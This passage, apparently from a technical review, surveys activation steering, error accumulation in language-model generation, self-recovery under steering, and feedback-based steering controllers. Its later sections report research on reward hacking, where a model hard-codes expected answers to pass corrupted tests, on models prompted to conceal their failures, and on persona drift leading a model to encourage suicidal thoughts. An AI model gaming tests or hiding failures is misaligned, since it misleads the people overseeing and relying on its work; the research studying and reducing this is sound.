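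The number of edited positions matters in some settings. When Gao and colleagues steered only the last prompt token of Gemma, they could steer ten times as strongly as when they steered the whole prompt before most outputs broke. Berg and Kaiser steered whole passages, and the altered cache changed a later choice even when they kept the words fixed.

The position and depth of the edits may also matter. Later tokens may rarely attend to a paragraph break. *VERS* also adds its vector about 70% of the way up the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so it directly alters keys and values in only about the last quarter of the layers. In Pustovit's experiments, editing only the last third of the layers had almost no effect on the code, while editing only the middle third worked as well on Qwen as editing every layer. A vector added at a middle layer on every step could therefore have a much stronger effect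 through the cache than the one in *VERS* did.

For the same reason, the replay does not directly confirm the claim about cache steering. Belitsky and colleagues edit every layer at one position, just before the answer starts, while *VERS* edits a few layers at many positions throughout the answer. A more informative test would repeat the replay while steering 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of tokens at the same layer and strength. If the change per unedited token rose faster than the share of edited entries, the edits would be reinforcing one another.

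### Draft models that read their own errors

Small errors in activations also arise without steering, and speculative decoding shows what happens when a model feeds them back to itself. In this technique, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and a larger target model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects.

Many draft models read the target model's activations, which contain more information than the text alone. But the target model has not processed the proposed tokens, so after the first proposal the draft model must estimate the activations itself. Each estimate is slightly wrong and becomes input to the next. *When Hidden States Drift* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with draft models that read the target's KV cache instead. The cache entries for the existing text stay accurate, but the draft model must still produce its own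 entries for the tokens it proposes.

The table shows the percentage of proposals that the target model, Qwen3-8B, accepted at each of seven steps. EAGLE-3 is a widely used draft model that feeds back its own activations. The combined model also reads the target's cache.

| Draft model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE-3, one layer | 63.8 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
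| Cache only, one layer | 49.4 | 42.7 | 39.7 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Cache only, four layers | 61.4 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Combined, one layer | 66.5 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 52.5 | 51.4 |

EAGLE-3 loses 7.2 points between the first and second steps but only 1.2 between the sixth and seventh. Its errors accumulate, but the losses shrink instead of growing exponentially, at least over seven steps.

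The chance that the target accepts a whole sequence falls much faster. Multiplying EAGLE-3's seven acceptance rates gives a 1.1% chance that the target accepts all seven proposals. If the acceptance rate had stayed at 63.8%, the chance would still have been 4.3%. Most failures in long drafts would therefore occur even if the acceptance rate never fell.

The four-layer cache model has a lower acceptance rate than EAGLE-3 at first but a higher one from the third step, as Liu and colleagues predicted. They argue that an activation is a summary made for the next prediction, so it may leave out details that matter several tokens later, while the cache keeps an entry for each past token. On this account, part of the decline in EAGLE-3's acceptance rate comes from missing information rather than accumulated error. The rate falls even though EAGLE-3's training exposes it to its own faulty activations.

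The comparison also favours the cache model because it has four layers and EAGLE-3 has one. When both had one layer, the cache model did worse than EAGLE-3 at every step and lost a slightly larger fraction of its initial rate. Liu and colleagues did not test a four-layer EAGLE-3, so the extra layers might explain some of the cache model's better results at later steps. They suggest that a shallow model can't form queries good enough to find the right cache entries.

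The combined model is a fairer test because it keeps a single layer, although it has extra components and started from a trained EAGLE-3. It beat EAGLE-3 by 2.7 points at the first step and 4.5 at the seventh. But with more training data and a full decoding system, the average number of tokens per check rose only from 5.01 to 5.04, while drafting took 5–10% longer. Access to accurate cache entries reduced the decline but did not remove it, because the draft model still built on its own proposals.

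## Whether generation recovers from a disturbance

Language models usually return to fluent text after reading a garbled passage, but they return to a task less reliably after reading their own mistakes. When a steering vector keeps pushing an answer off topic, models rarely announce a correction and recover. In the main experiment on this question, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer and improved it in 3.8% of cases, and four smaller models did so in under 1%. Off-topic text alone can trigger such a restart, but continued steering makes restarts less likely and less successful.

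### How far errors can add up

During training, a language model predicts each token from existing text, but during generation it also conditions on its own earlier output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Because the model trains only on correct prefixes, a mistake may leave it with a prefix unlike those it was trained on, making another mistake more likely, even without steering.

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose that the program makes errors at an average rate of ε per step, measured over T steps in situations that the expert's own actions led to. If errors have no aftereffects, the expected total is Tε. In the worst case it is T²ε, a bound that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take from earlier work by Ross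 and Bagnell. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the two limits are 1 mistake and 100 mistakes. The total depends on what happens after an error:

| After an error | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Later steps are unaffected | 1 |
| Every step is wrong until the program recovers, with a 20% chance per step | 4.6 |
| Every step is wrong until a second error cancels the first | 28.7 |
| Every later step is wrong | 37.2 |
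| Every later step is wrong, and the first step always is | 100 |

The last row reaches the upper limit because ε is only an average. A program that always gets the first step wrong, but would make no other errors on correct prefixes, has an average error rate of 1% over 100 steps. The third row follows a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from an example of sequence prediction:

expected mistakes = T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

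Even a modest chance of recovery slows the growth in total mistakes as the sequence gets longer. If the sequence doubles to 200 steps, the total in the second row roughly doubles, to 9.3 mistakes, while the total in the fourth row triples, to 114.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training method that gives the program practice at recovering. The program acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches with the right actions, and the program trains on those labels too. If one wrong action adds at most u to the loss when the expert takes over afterward, the extra loss over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the program itself creates. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

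Later theoretical results are more favorable to ordinary training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyzes training with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. It proves that total error grows at most linearly with length, even without practice at recovering, if the expert is deterministic, the same model acts at every step, and some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. In the paper's small tests of language generation, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear than in control tasks.

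Without that assumption, errors can grow with length even if the model's mistakes are never fed back to it. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with sequences of H binary tokens. One in every H contexts should be followed by all ones and the rest by coin flips, but a single parameter must fit both. The logarithmic loss counts the rare context's misfit at all H tokens, so training fits the common contexts worse in order to fit the rare one better. Even with unlimited data, the resulting error is larger than the best achievable error by a factor proportional to H. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) had shown that such amplification is avoidable in principle, but that there is a limit to how much efficient algorithms can reduce it. Worse performance on long texts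 is therefore not enough to show that a model fails to recover from its errors. To test recovery, researchers have to change the prefix and measure the effect on the text that follows.

### Two measurements of exposure bias

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, a different group from the one that studied reasoning triggers, made this comparison with a 16-layer transformer and a 3-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia. Each test began with 20 words from a real article. The next 20 to 60 words came either from the article or from the model, and the model then wrote 20 more. They scored these final words and computed

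ratio = score after the article's words / score after the model's words

The ratio would be above 1 if reading its own text harmed the model, and it would rise with the length of the prefix if the harm accumulated. For the transformer, it stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 across five measures of quality and diversity, with no consistent rise. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, model-written prefixes lowered their ratings of the continuation's quality by 0.02–0.04 points and of its consistency with the context by 0.11–0.13, with no clear trend.

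A second test compared probabilities instead of finished text. He and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from a larger one, so they could treat the larger model's probabilities as the truth. By one of their two distance measures, the small model's next-word probabilities were 1–3% further from the truth when it continued its own text than when it continued the larger model's. That gap did not grow with the length of the text either.

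He et al. then shuffled the words of the prefix. Text generated immediately after a shuffled prefix scored 6–10% worse than text generated after an intact one, but the gap shrank as the model wrote more words between the shuffled passage and the scored one. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it prevents errors from accumulating.

Self-recovery here means that the output returns to ordinary prose, even if it doesn't return to the original subject. The automatic scores compared the output with thousands of real passages on all kinds of topics. In one example, a long run of random words followed a prompt that introduced an air force officer. The model then wrote a mostly grammatical passage about the death of a political party's vice president. A model can also recover by not using the earlier text. As He and colleagues point out, a model that chose every word independently of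 the context would have no exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They had the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. Their reference was a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia. At each token, they measured the error as the average of log(reference probability / GPT-2 probability) over the tokens the reference would choose. Then they compared the error on GPT-2's own text with the error on real text:

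excess(l) = [R(l) − l·ε(l)] / [l·ε(l)]

Here R(l) is the total error over the first l tokens of GPT-2's own text, and ε(l) is the average error per token on real text. An excess of zero would mean errors did not accumulate.

The excess was 61% under greedy decoding, 39% under ordinary sampling and 25% when Arora and colleagues made sampling more random. Repetition fell in the same order, so loops may account for much of the excess under greedy decoding. Perplexity on real text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on real text, but only 0.40 with the error on generated text. A measurement on fixed text is therefore a weak predictor of how far a model will drift in free generation.

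Judging by Arora and colleagues' own figures, the total error appears to grow much more slowly than the nearly quadratic rate they describe. If the excess under greedy decoding rose in a straight line to 61% at 512 tokens, doubling the text from 256 to 512 tokens would multiply the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. The total at 512 tokens would be 1.6 times what it would be without accumulation, whereas the worst-case bound allows 512 times.

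Much of the disagreement with He and colleagues comes from text length. Under ordinary sampling, which both groups used, the error averages 39% above normal. If that excess grows in a straight line, it reaches 79% at the last token but is only 9% at the sixtieth. That is closer to the 1–3% that He and colleagues measured, but it doesn't remove the conflict. They also reported much the same results with prefixes of 100 words, where the same line predicts about 15%.

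The two groups also measured error differently. The distances that He and colleagues used have an upper limit, while a log ratio can become very large when GPT-2 assigns almost no probability to a token that the reference favours. He and colleagues trained and tested their small model on the same kind of text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages and judged by how closely it matched a model specialised in Wikipedia. The reference is also less reliable on strange text. For example, when GPT-2 repeats a sentence for the tenth time, neither model reliably predicts what a person would write next.

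### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Fluent text can contain wrong answers, so newer studies use tasks in which a program can check every step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without error. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, was almost perfect on the first turn but had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without error.

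To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Larger models handled long histories better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

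In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) ran a similar experiment within a single answer. Models had to translate a DNA sequence letter by letter, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. Each correct letter depends only on the matching letter in the prompt, so one error should not lead to another. Yet when the researchers corrupted earlier letters and had the model write the next one again, the model was less likely to get it right. Correcting earlier mistakes improved accuracy, but the effect was smaller than that of adding mistakes.

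The share of errors in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters, so a short run of correct letters does not cancel a bad start. Length had its own effect, but 95% of it had appeared by about the 67th letter, so errors in the text explain continued decline better than length does. Across the benchmark's tasks, Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of an answer's earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later items were correct. This figure exaggerates the effect of the errors, because difficult problems cause mistakes both early and late.

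Models also tend to repeat the specific mistakes they have read. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers to graduate-level multiple-choice questions into the conversation. More than 75% of the wrong answers that seven models then gave were already in the conversation. Chance would produce about 33% if the conversation contained one of three wrong options. The models also became more confident after reading an answer, even a wrong one.

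A simple formula in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how such an effect could build up. Each step has a basic failure rate q, and every earlier failure raises the risk in proportion to a constant c:

q(t) = q + c·[q(1) + … + q(t−1)] = q·(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the risk reaches 7.1% at step 100, and the expected number of failures is 3.1 instead of 1. With c = 0.05, the predicted risk passes 100% before step 100, so the formula can hold only for a limited number of steps. The paper does not estimate c from data.

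Reasoning before each answer can stop earlier errors from causing later ones. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models that reasoned first were equally accurate at turn 100 regardless of the share of errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models that did not reason, removing the history also helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

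A model can't recover from errors as easily within one chain of reasoning, because it has to build on its earlier steps. *FoE* (2026) traced errors in reasoning models back to the first wrong value or assumption. Correcting that first error strongly reduced new errors, but correcting a later one usually didn't stop them while the first remained in the text. Recovery can therefore depend on which error a model corrects, not only on whether it notices an error.

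### Recovery while the steering continues

In all of these experiments, the disturbance was in the text, and nothing continued to disturb the model as it generated. The steering-response model predicts that when steering is applied at every step, the shift in alignment settles at a constant nonzero level. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a model sometimes returns to its task while it is still being steered.

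In one experiment, researchers asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability, and boosted one sparse autoencoder feature at every generated token of the answer. They chose features with concrete meanings unrelated to the question and adjusted the strength for each feature so that the first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while a feature for body positions was boosted, it wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

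McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They had another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the text explicitly announced a new start and score each attempt. They counted a response as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and recovered in 3.8%, so about half of the responses with restarts improved. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B restarted in at most 1.2% of responses and recovered in under 1%. The largest model recovered most often, but five models from two families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of training.

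Without steering, the five models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Their answers averaged 91 out of 100, so they had little to correct. The result rules out a general tendency to restart, but it doesn't show whether restarts depend on the steering itself or on the bad text it produces.

Recovery also occurs with vectors that do not come from sparse autoencoders. When the vectors came from the model's activations on random Wikipedia titles, Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses. But McKenzie and colleagues added all the vectors to the residual stream at a single layer, which they chose for this model partly because recovery was easier to observe there.

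Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering led to the repetition typical of collapse. In a separate test of ten strengths, the recovery rate peaked at a strength just below the one used in the main experiment. The peak rate was 1.0%, lower than 3.8% because this test did not adjust the strength separately for each feature. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because 1.0% of the roughly 226 responses at each strength is only about two recoveries.

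### What triggers a restart

A model could restart its answer because its activations are unusual or because the text it has written so far is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the beginnings of steered, off-topic answers as if it had written them, then let it continue freely.

| Condition | Responses | Restarted | Share of restarts that improved the answer |
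|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first 500 characters supplied | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 1,100 characters supplied | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 1,500 characters supplied | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, first 2,000 characters supplied | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart. Multiplying the two percentages gives a recovery in about 7–13% of responses without steering and 1–1.5% with it. Steering produces the text that prompts a correction, but it also makes the correction harder.

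The steered rate here is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because McKenzie and colleagues needed answers that had stayed off topic long enough to supply up to 2,000 characters, which excluded cases where the model had corrected itself early. They kept only overall figures for the steered runs, so the comparison at each length is approximate.

The test is strong evidence that a restart can arise through the text route, but it does not measure the stored-state route. The unsteered model processed the off-topic text from scratch, which removed both the altered cache entries and the ongoing steering. Either one could have suppressed restarts in the steered runs. A crossed design, like the one Berg and Kaiser used for choices between zones, could separate the two by switching the steering off partway through and continuing generation once from the steered cache and once from a rebuilt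 one.

Even without steering, about nine in ten continuations contained no announced restart. Some of these may have returned to the question without comment. Others may have stayed on the wrong subject, in which case the text alone would have been enough to sustain the drift after the steering stopped.

### Staying on topic after a restart

After a restart, the model must keep answering the question while the vector still pushes it away. McKenzie and colleagues tested how much the new on-topic words help it do so, using 447 recoveries and a separate score for relevance:

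| Text under steering | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no text supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic passage by the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Text the steered model wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage was as long as the text after the restart. It raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for the model's own restart. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic words explain roughly half of the improvement, and offer three possible explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be better context than a general passage on the subject, correcting itself may activate other mechanisms inside the model, or the model may use the disturbance as a clue to what to suppress.

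Selection is another possible explanation. The paper defines a recovery as a response whose final attempt improved on the first, so the third row contains only restarts that succeeded, while the second contains every continuation. In the matched runs described above, only about half of the steered restarts led to an improvement, so leaving out the failures could raise the average considerably. A fairer comparison would include all restarts, or start several new steered continuations from just after each restart.

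After a restart, the context also includes the model's off-topic attempt and its statement that this was a mistake, along with the beginning of the new answer, while the supplied passage contains only on-topic text. A sentence that rejects the wrong subject may work like an instruction for the rest of the answer, which would still be an effect of the text. Supplying the same words to a new steered run would show how much of the recovery is due to them.

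### Features, prompts and practice

To look for a mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues compared activations on correct question–answer pairs with activations on pairs in which the answer belonged to another question, and found 26 features that distinguished the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. The first attempts were about as good as before, so zeroing the features did not simply weaken the steering. When they instead removed random features of similar activity, the recovery rate was 4.2%, which could differ from 3.8% by chance.

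These features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened without them. They don't form a simple detector for off-topic text, because several were more active when the text was on topic. On 20 new questions, recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8% without the 26 features. Each condition had fewer than 240 responses, so the counts fell from about 12 to 9, which is weak evidence on its own.

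Across 146 recoveries, the features were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part as in answers that needed no correction. After the restart, they were still 2.1 times as active. So even when the text had recovered, the model's activations had not fully returned to normal, perhaps because the steering vector was still present.

A prompt had a much larger effect than removing the features. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject whenever it noticed it was going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed at about half. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but no higher success rate. However, those examples contained no steering, so they did not train the model to write a good answer while it was being steered.

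### Recovery without an announcement

These percentages count only recoveries marked by a phrase such as "let me try again". An answer that begins with cooking terms and gradually returns to closets without such a phrase counts as a single attempt. All the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed was of this unmarked kind. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller models may therefore partly reflect how often they use such phrases rather than how often they recover.

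McKenzie and colleagues tried to count silent recoveries with a judge that rated whether each response moved from off-topic to on-topic text. To check the judge, they had a person rate 40 responses without seeing its scores. The person's ratings averaged 3.3 out of 10 for the responses that the judge had scored at least 8. The responses wrongly scored as recoveries included some that had never left the subject, some in another language and some with mild off-topic content throughout. McKenzie and colleagues therefore did not use the judge's scores for any of their results.

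A researcher could score the relevance of each successive 50-token stretch separately, so that no judge has to recognise a recovery. They could then select responses whose early stretches were off topic and track the later scores with steering left on and with it switched off. Some low scores would be followed by higher ones just because scores vary, so the researcher could use one judge's scores to select the responses and another's to track them.

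## Adjusting the intervention by feedback

A steering rule that depends on the current activation can stop pushing once the activation has moved far enough, so repeated pushes don't necessarily add up. In most tests, such rules damage the text less than a fixed push does, but on coding tasks that ran for up to 120 turns, a fixed push worked about as well. Most of these rules respond only to the current token, though one controller also averages over roughly the last five. The proof that this controller is stable covers only a linear model.

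### Addition, caps and floors

Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether the model is far from the intended behaviour or already there. Engineers call this open-loop control. A closed-loop rule measures how far the model is from that behaviour and adjusts the intervention accordingly.

The simplest measurement is the projection p = v·h, which gives the position of an activation h along a steering vector v of length 1. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compare three rules:

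addition: h′ = h + s·v, so p′ = p + s

cap: h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)·v, so p′ = min(p, τ)

floor: h′ = h + max(0, τ − p)·v, so p′ = max(p, τ)

Addition has a fixed strength s, while the cap and the floor have a threshold τ. In this invented example, s is 3 and τ is 2:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection before steering | −4 | 1 | 6 |
| After addition | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| After a cap | −4 | 1 | 2 |
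| After a floor | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Addition moves token C from 6 to 9, although it was already furthest along. The floor leaves C alone and raises the other two.

Applying a floor a second time has no further effect, whereas each addition moves the activation again. Suppose a recurrent network's state carries its component along v forward unchanged and receives no other input in that direction. Adding 3 at each of fifty tokens would take that component from −4 to 146. A floor of 2 would raise it to 2 at the first token and leave it there.

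In a transformer, the residual stream starts anew at each token, so injections do not accumulate at the point of injection. A floor can still limit accumulation through the text. If earlier steering has produced words that raise the projection at later tokens, the floor adds less there, while addition keeps adding the same amount. But both rules act on one direction, usually at one layer. They do not limit what builds up in the layers above through attention, and they cannot remove a bad word the model has already written.

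To limit accumulation, a correction that depends on the current state has to shrink as the activation approaches its target. Wang and Reid's edit to recurrent states also depends on the current state, but it grows as the state grows, so it can compound.

### Capping in long conversations and coding tasks

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced activation capping in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded the average activations of three models playing characters from a list of 275, such as a jester or an oracle. They then subtracted the average over the characters from each model's activations in its usual role as a helpful assistant. The projection onto the resulting vector indicates how close a model is to its default persona.

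The projection changed during conversations even without steering. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near their default, while emotional disclosures and questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own workings moved it away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues report that clamping the projection to its normal range reduced such responses without degrading capabilities. Feedback can therefore counteract drift caused by the conversation.

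Drift away from the assistant lowers the projection, so clamping has to raise it. In the terms above this is a floor, despite the name. A cap and a floor differ only in the vector's direction, since a cap along v is a floor along −v.

Meek and colleagues applied capping to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a test without doing the intended task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, such as by hard-coding the expected answers. They built the vector by contrasting reasoning passages in which the model hacked with ones in which it declined to, and intervened at one layer on every reasoning token. To check the model's ability, they also gave it the original problems with correct tests. The table shows percentages of 60 attempts.

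| Rule | Hacked the tests | Submitted honestly | Solved the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap at 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap at −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap at −16 | 0 | 85 | 73 |
| Addition of −2 | 3 | 80 | 72 |
| Addition of −6 | 0 | 78 | 77 |
| Addition of −8 | 0 | 77 | 70 |

Capping had no clear advantage. With 60 attempts, the 90% confidence interval around a solve rate of 75% is 65% to 83%, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Another fixed push, using a vector trained to make honest statements more likely and hacking less likely, gave the best overall result. It eliminated hacking, and the model solved 82% of the original problems.

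This is some of the best evidence that steering at every step does not have to compound into collapse. The model received the same intervention at every reasoning token for up to 120 turns, yet still solved the problems at about its usual rate. A suitable direction and a modest strength may matter more than feedback.

With a vector built from the model's references to a written set of rules against hacking, floors at 5, 10 and 16.5 left hacking rates of 22%, 20% and 10%, while adding the same vector at a strength of 8 cut the rate to 3%. But a floor adds nothing to tokens already above it, so the two methods did not intervene with equal strength.

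The argument for capping is that it disturbs the activations less than addition does. Meek and colleagues measured the average push per token relative to the normal spread of activations, counting untouched tokens as zero, and found it was smaller with capping. They point out that if every edit risks a harmful side effect, editing fewer tokens lowers the total risk. If one edit in 15,000 caused a fatal error, steering every token of a 15,000-token answer would cause one such error on average, while steering a tenth of them would cause 0.1. Their solve rates do not show this benefit, perhaps because the fixed push did too little damage for capping to improve on.

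The right threshold also depends on the kind of text. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to ordinary written tasks, the distribution of projections changed, and they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new settings. In a long answer that moves between code, explanation and dialogue, a single threshold could therefore be too strict in one part and too loose in another.

### Corrections that depend on distance

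In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compare a fixed push with two rules that act only on tokens below a boundary m. A classifier trained to separate desired from undesired answers supplies the boundary. For tokens with p < m, the rules are

target: p′ = μ + α·σ

mirror: p′ = p + 2α·(m − p)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projection over desired answers. Both rules leave tokens unchanged if their projection is at or above the boundary m. The target rule moves all other tokens to the same projection, so a token just below the boundary can move far. The mirror rule moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary. With m = 0 and α = 1, it changes a projection of −4 to 4 and one of −0.1 to 0.1. It can still overshoot. At α = 4, which Herbster and colleagues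 used, it changes −4 to 28.

Llama 3.3 70B received system prompts that told it to conceal its own failures or to treat distressed users dismissively, and was then steered towards honesty or compassion. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives these scores and the accuracy on MMLU at the same steering settings.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
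|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed push | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The mirror rule preserved the most ability but also changed the behaviour least, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. The target rule did badly on MMLU under honesty steering because neutral text often fell below the boundary, which made the rule correct tokens that had nothing to do with honesty. Feedback helps only if the measurement separates tokens that need steering from those that do not.

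Answer length shows the problem with a fixed push more clearly. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion at a strength of 4 or more, average length rose from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens. Under the target and mirror rules, it stayed at or below the length of ordinary compassionate answers. They capped these answers at 1,024 tokens, which implies that most of the fixed-push answers reached or nearly reached the limit, and the increase might have been larger without it. But a strength of 4 is twice the setting they chose as best, and the same sweep on Qwen3.6-27B did not lengthen answers. The result therefore shows only that a strong fixed push can keep a model from stopping.

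Their conversations are a more direct test of accumulation, because the steering settings stayed the same from turn to turn. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of four-word sequences that recurred within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed push. It rose less under the target rule and stayed stable under the mirror rule. Coherence declined only under the fixed push. In five-turn conversations about honesty, this repetition stayed below 5% for all three methods.

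The growth over ten turns would be expected if repetitive text or altered cache entries made later replies worse. But the fixed push also started closer to breakdown, scoring 87 for coherence on single answers, compared with 95 for the mirror rule. A weaker fixed push might have remained stable too. Herbster and colleagues did not compare the rules at settings where both produced the same compassion and coherence in the first turn.

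Much of the effect came from steering the prompt rather than from corrections during the answer. With steering on only the generated tokens, honesty reached 38–42, compared with 62–77 when steering also covered the prompt. Steering the prompt probably weakened the malicious instruction before the model wrote anything.

### A controller with a short memory

Eshraghi and colleagues' controller keeps the steering strength fixed and adjusts how often it steers. It carries out five steps at each token.

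1. It measures alignment, as in the steering-response model:

y(t) = (h(t)·u − μ)/σ

Here u is the steering vector, with its sign chosen so that a higher value is always better. The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from a separate set of calibration texts.

2. It computes the error, the distance from a chosen target y*:

e(t) = y* − y(t)

The experiments used y* = 0.75, so the target was three quarters of a standard deviation above the typical level.

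3. It updates a running average of the errors, called a leaky integral:

E(t) = (1 − β)·E(t−1) + β·e(t)

With β = 0.2, errors from more than about five tokens ago count for little.

4. It sets the probability of steering:

q(t) = q₀ + κp·e(t) + κi·E(t), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The gains κp and κi, set to 1.0 and 0.2, weight the current error and the average error. Eshraghi and colleagues tuned q₀ so that the controller steered a chosen share of tokens, called its budget.

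5. It draws a random number and steers the token with probability q(t).

Suppose q₀ is 0.1 and alignment stays at 0.5, so the error is 0.25. At the first token, the leaky integral is 0.05 and the steering probability is 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.36. If the error persists, the integral rises to 0.25 and the probability to 0.40, so the integral has a small influence at these gains. In general, the response to a lasting error is about 17% larger than to an error of the same size that changes sign at every token.

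### What the stability theorem proves

A feedback loop can cause oscillations of its own if it reacts too strongly. Eshraghi and colleagues rule this out for the steering-response model, in which a fraction φ of a shift in alignment persists to the next token and each steered token adds a gain g. Their sufficient condition is

0 ≤ φ − g·κp < 1

0 ≤ g·κi < (2 − β)·(1 + φ − g·κp)/β

If both lines hold, the average error converges to a constant and its variance stays bounded. The first line limits the reaction to the current error so that it doesn't reverse the error at the next token. The second limits the reaction to past errors. With the gains used in the experiments, the second line follows from the first, and the condition reduces to g ≤ φ. Nobody can check whether the two language models meet this condition without estimates of φ and g for them.

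Because φ is below 1 in the model, the process would settle even without feedback. The theorem therefore shows only that feedback does not destabilise it, not that feedback can stop runaway growth. If alignment keeps rising by itself, the gate can only withhold further pushes, because it has no way to push in the opposite direction.

The linear proof also assumes that q(t) never reaches 0 or 1, which looks doubtful at the published gains. With κp = 1, a one-standard-deviation change in alignment is enough to move this probability across its whole range. If alignment followed a normal distribution with the same spread as in the calibration texts, q(t) would lie strictly between 0 and 1 for at most about 38% of tokens. The spread may be smaller during steering, but the controller may still often act as an on–off switch, which the proof does not cover.

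Even in the linear model, alignment does not quite reach the target. With b for the level at which it settles without steering, the remaining error is

e = [(1 − φ)·(y* − b) − g·q₀] / [1 − φ + g·(κp + κi)]

An ordinary integral would keep growing until the error was zero. The leaky integral gives old errors less and less weight, so under a constant error it settles at the value of that error and acts like a slightly higher κp. If the error reached zero, the extra steering would stop, and alignment would usually fall again.

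With φ = 0.9, g = 0.2, b = 0 and q₀ = 0.1, the remaining error is 0.16, so alignment settles at 0.59, below the target of 0.75. Without the integral, the error would be 0.18. Steering every token would take alignment to 2.0. In this example, the feedback prevents most of the build-up, almost entirely by responding to the current token.

### The controller at equal budgets

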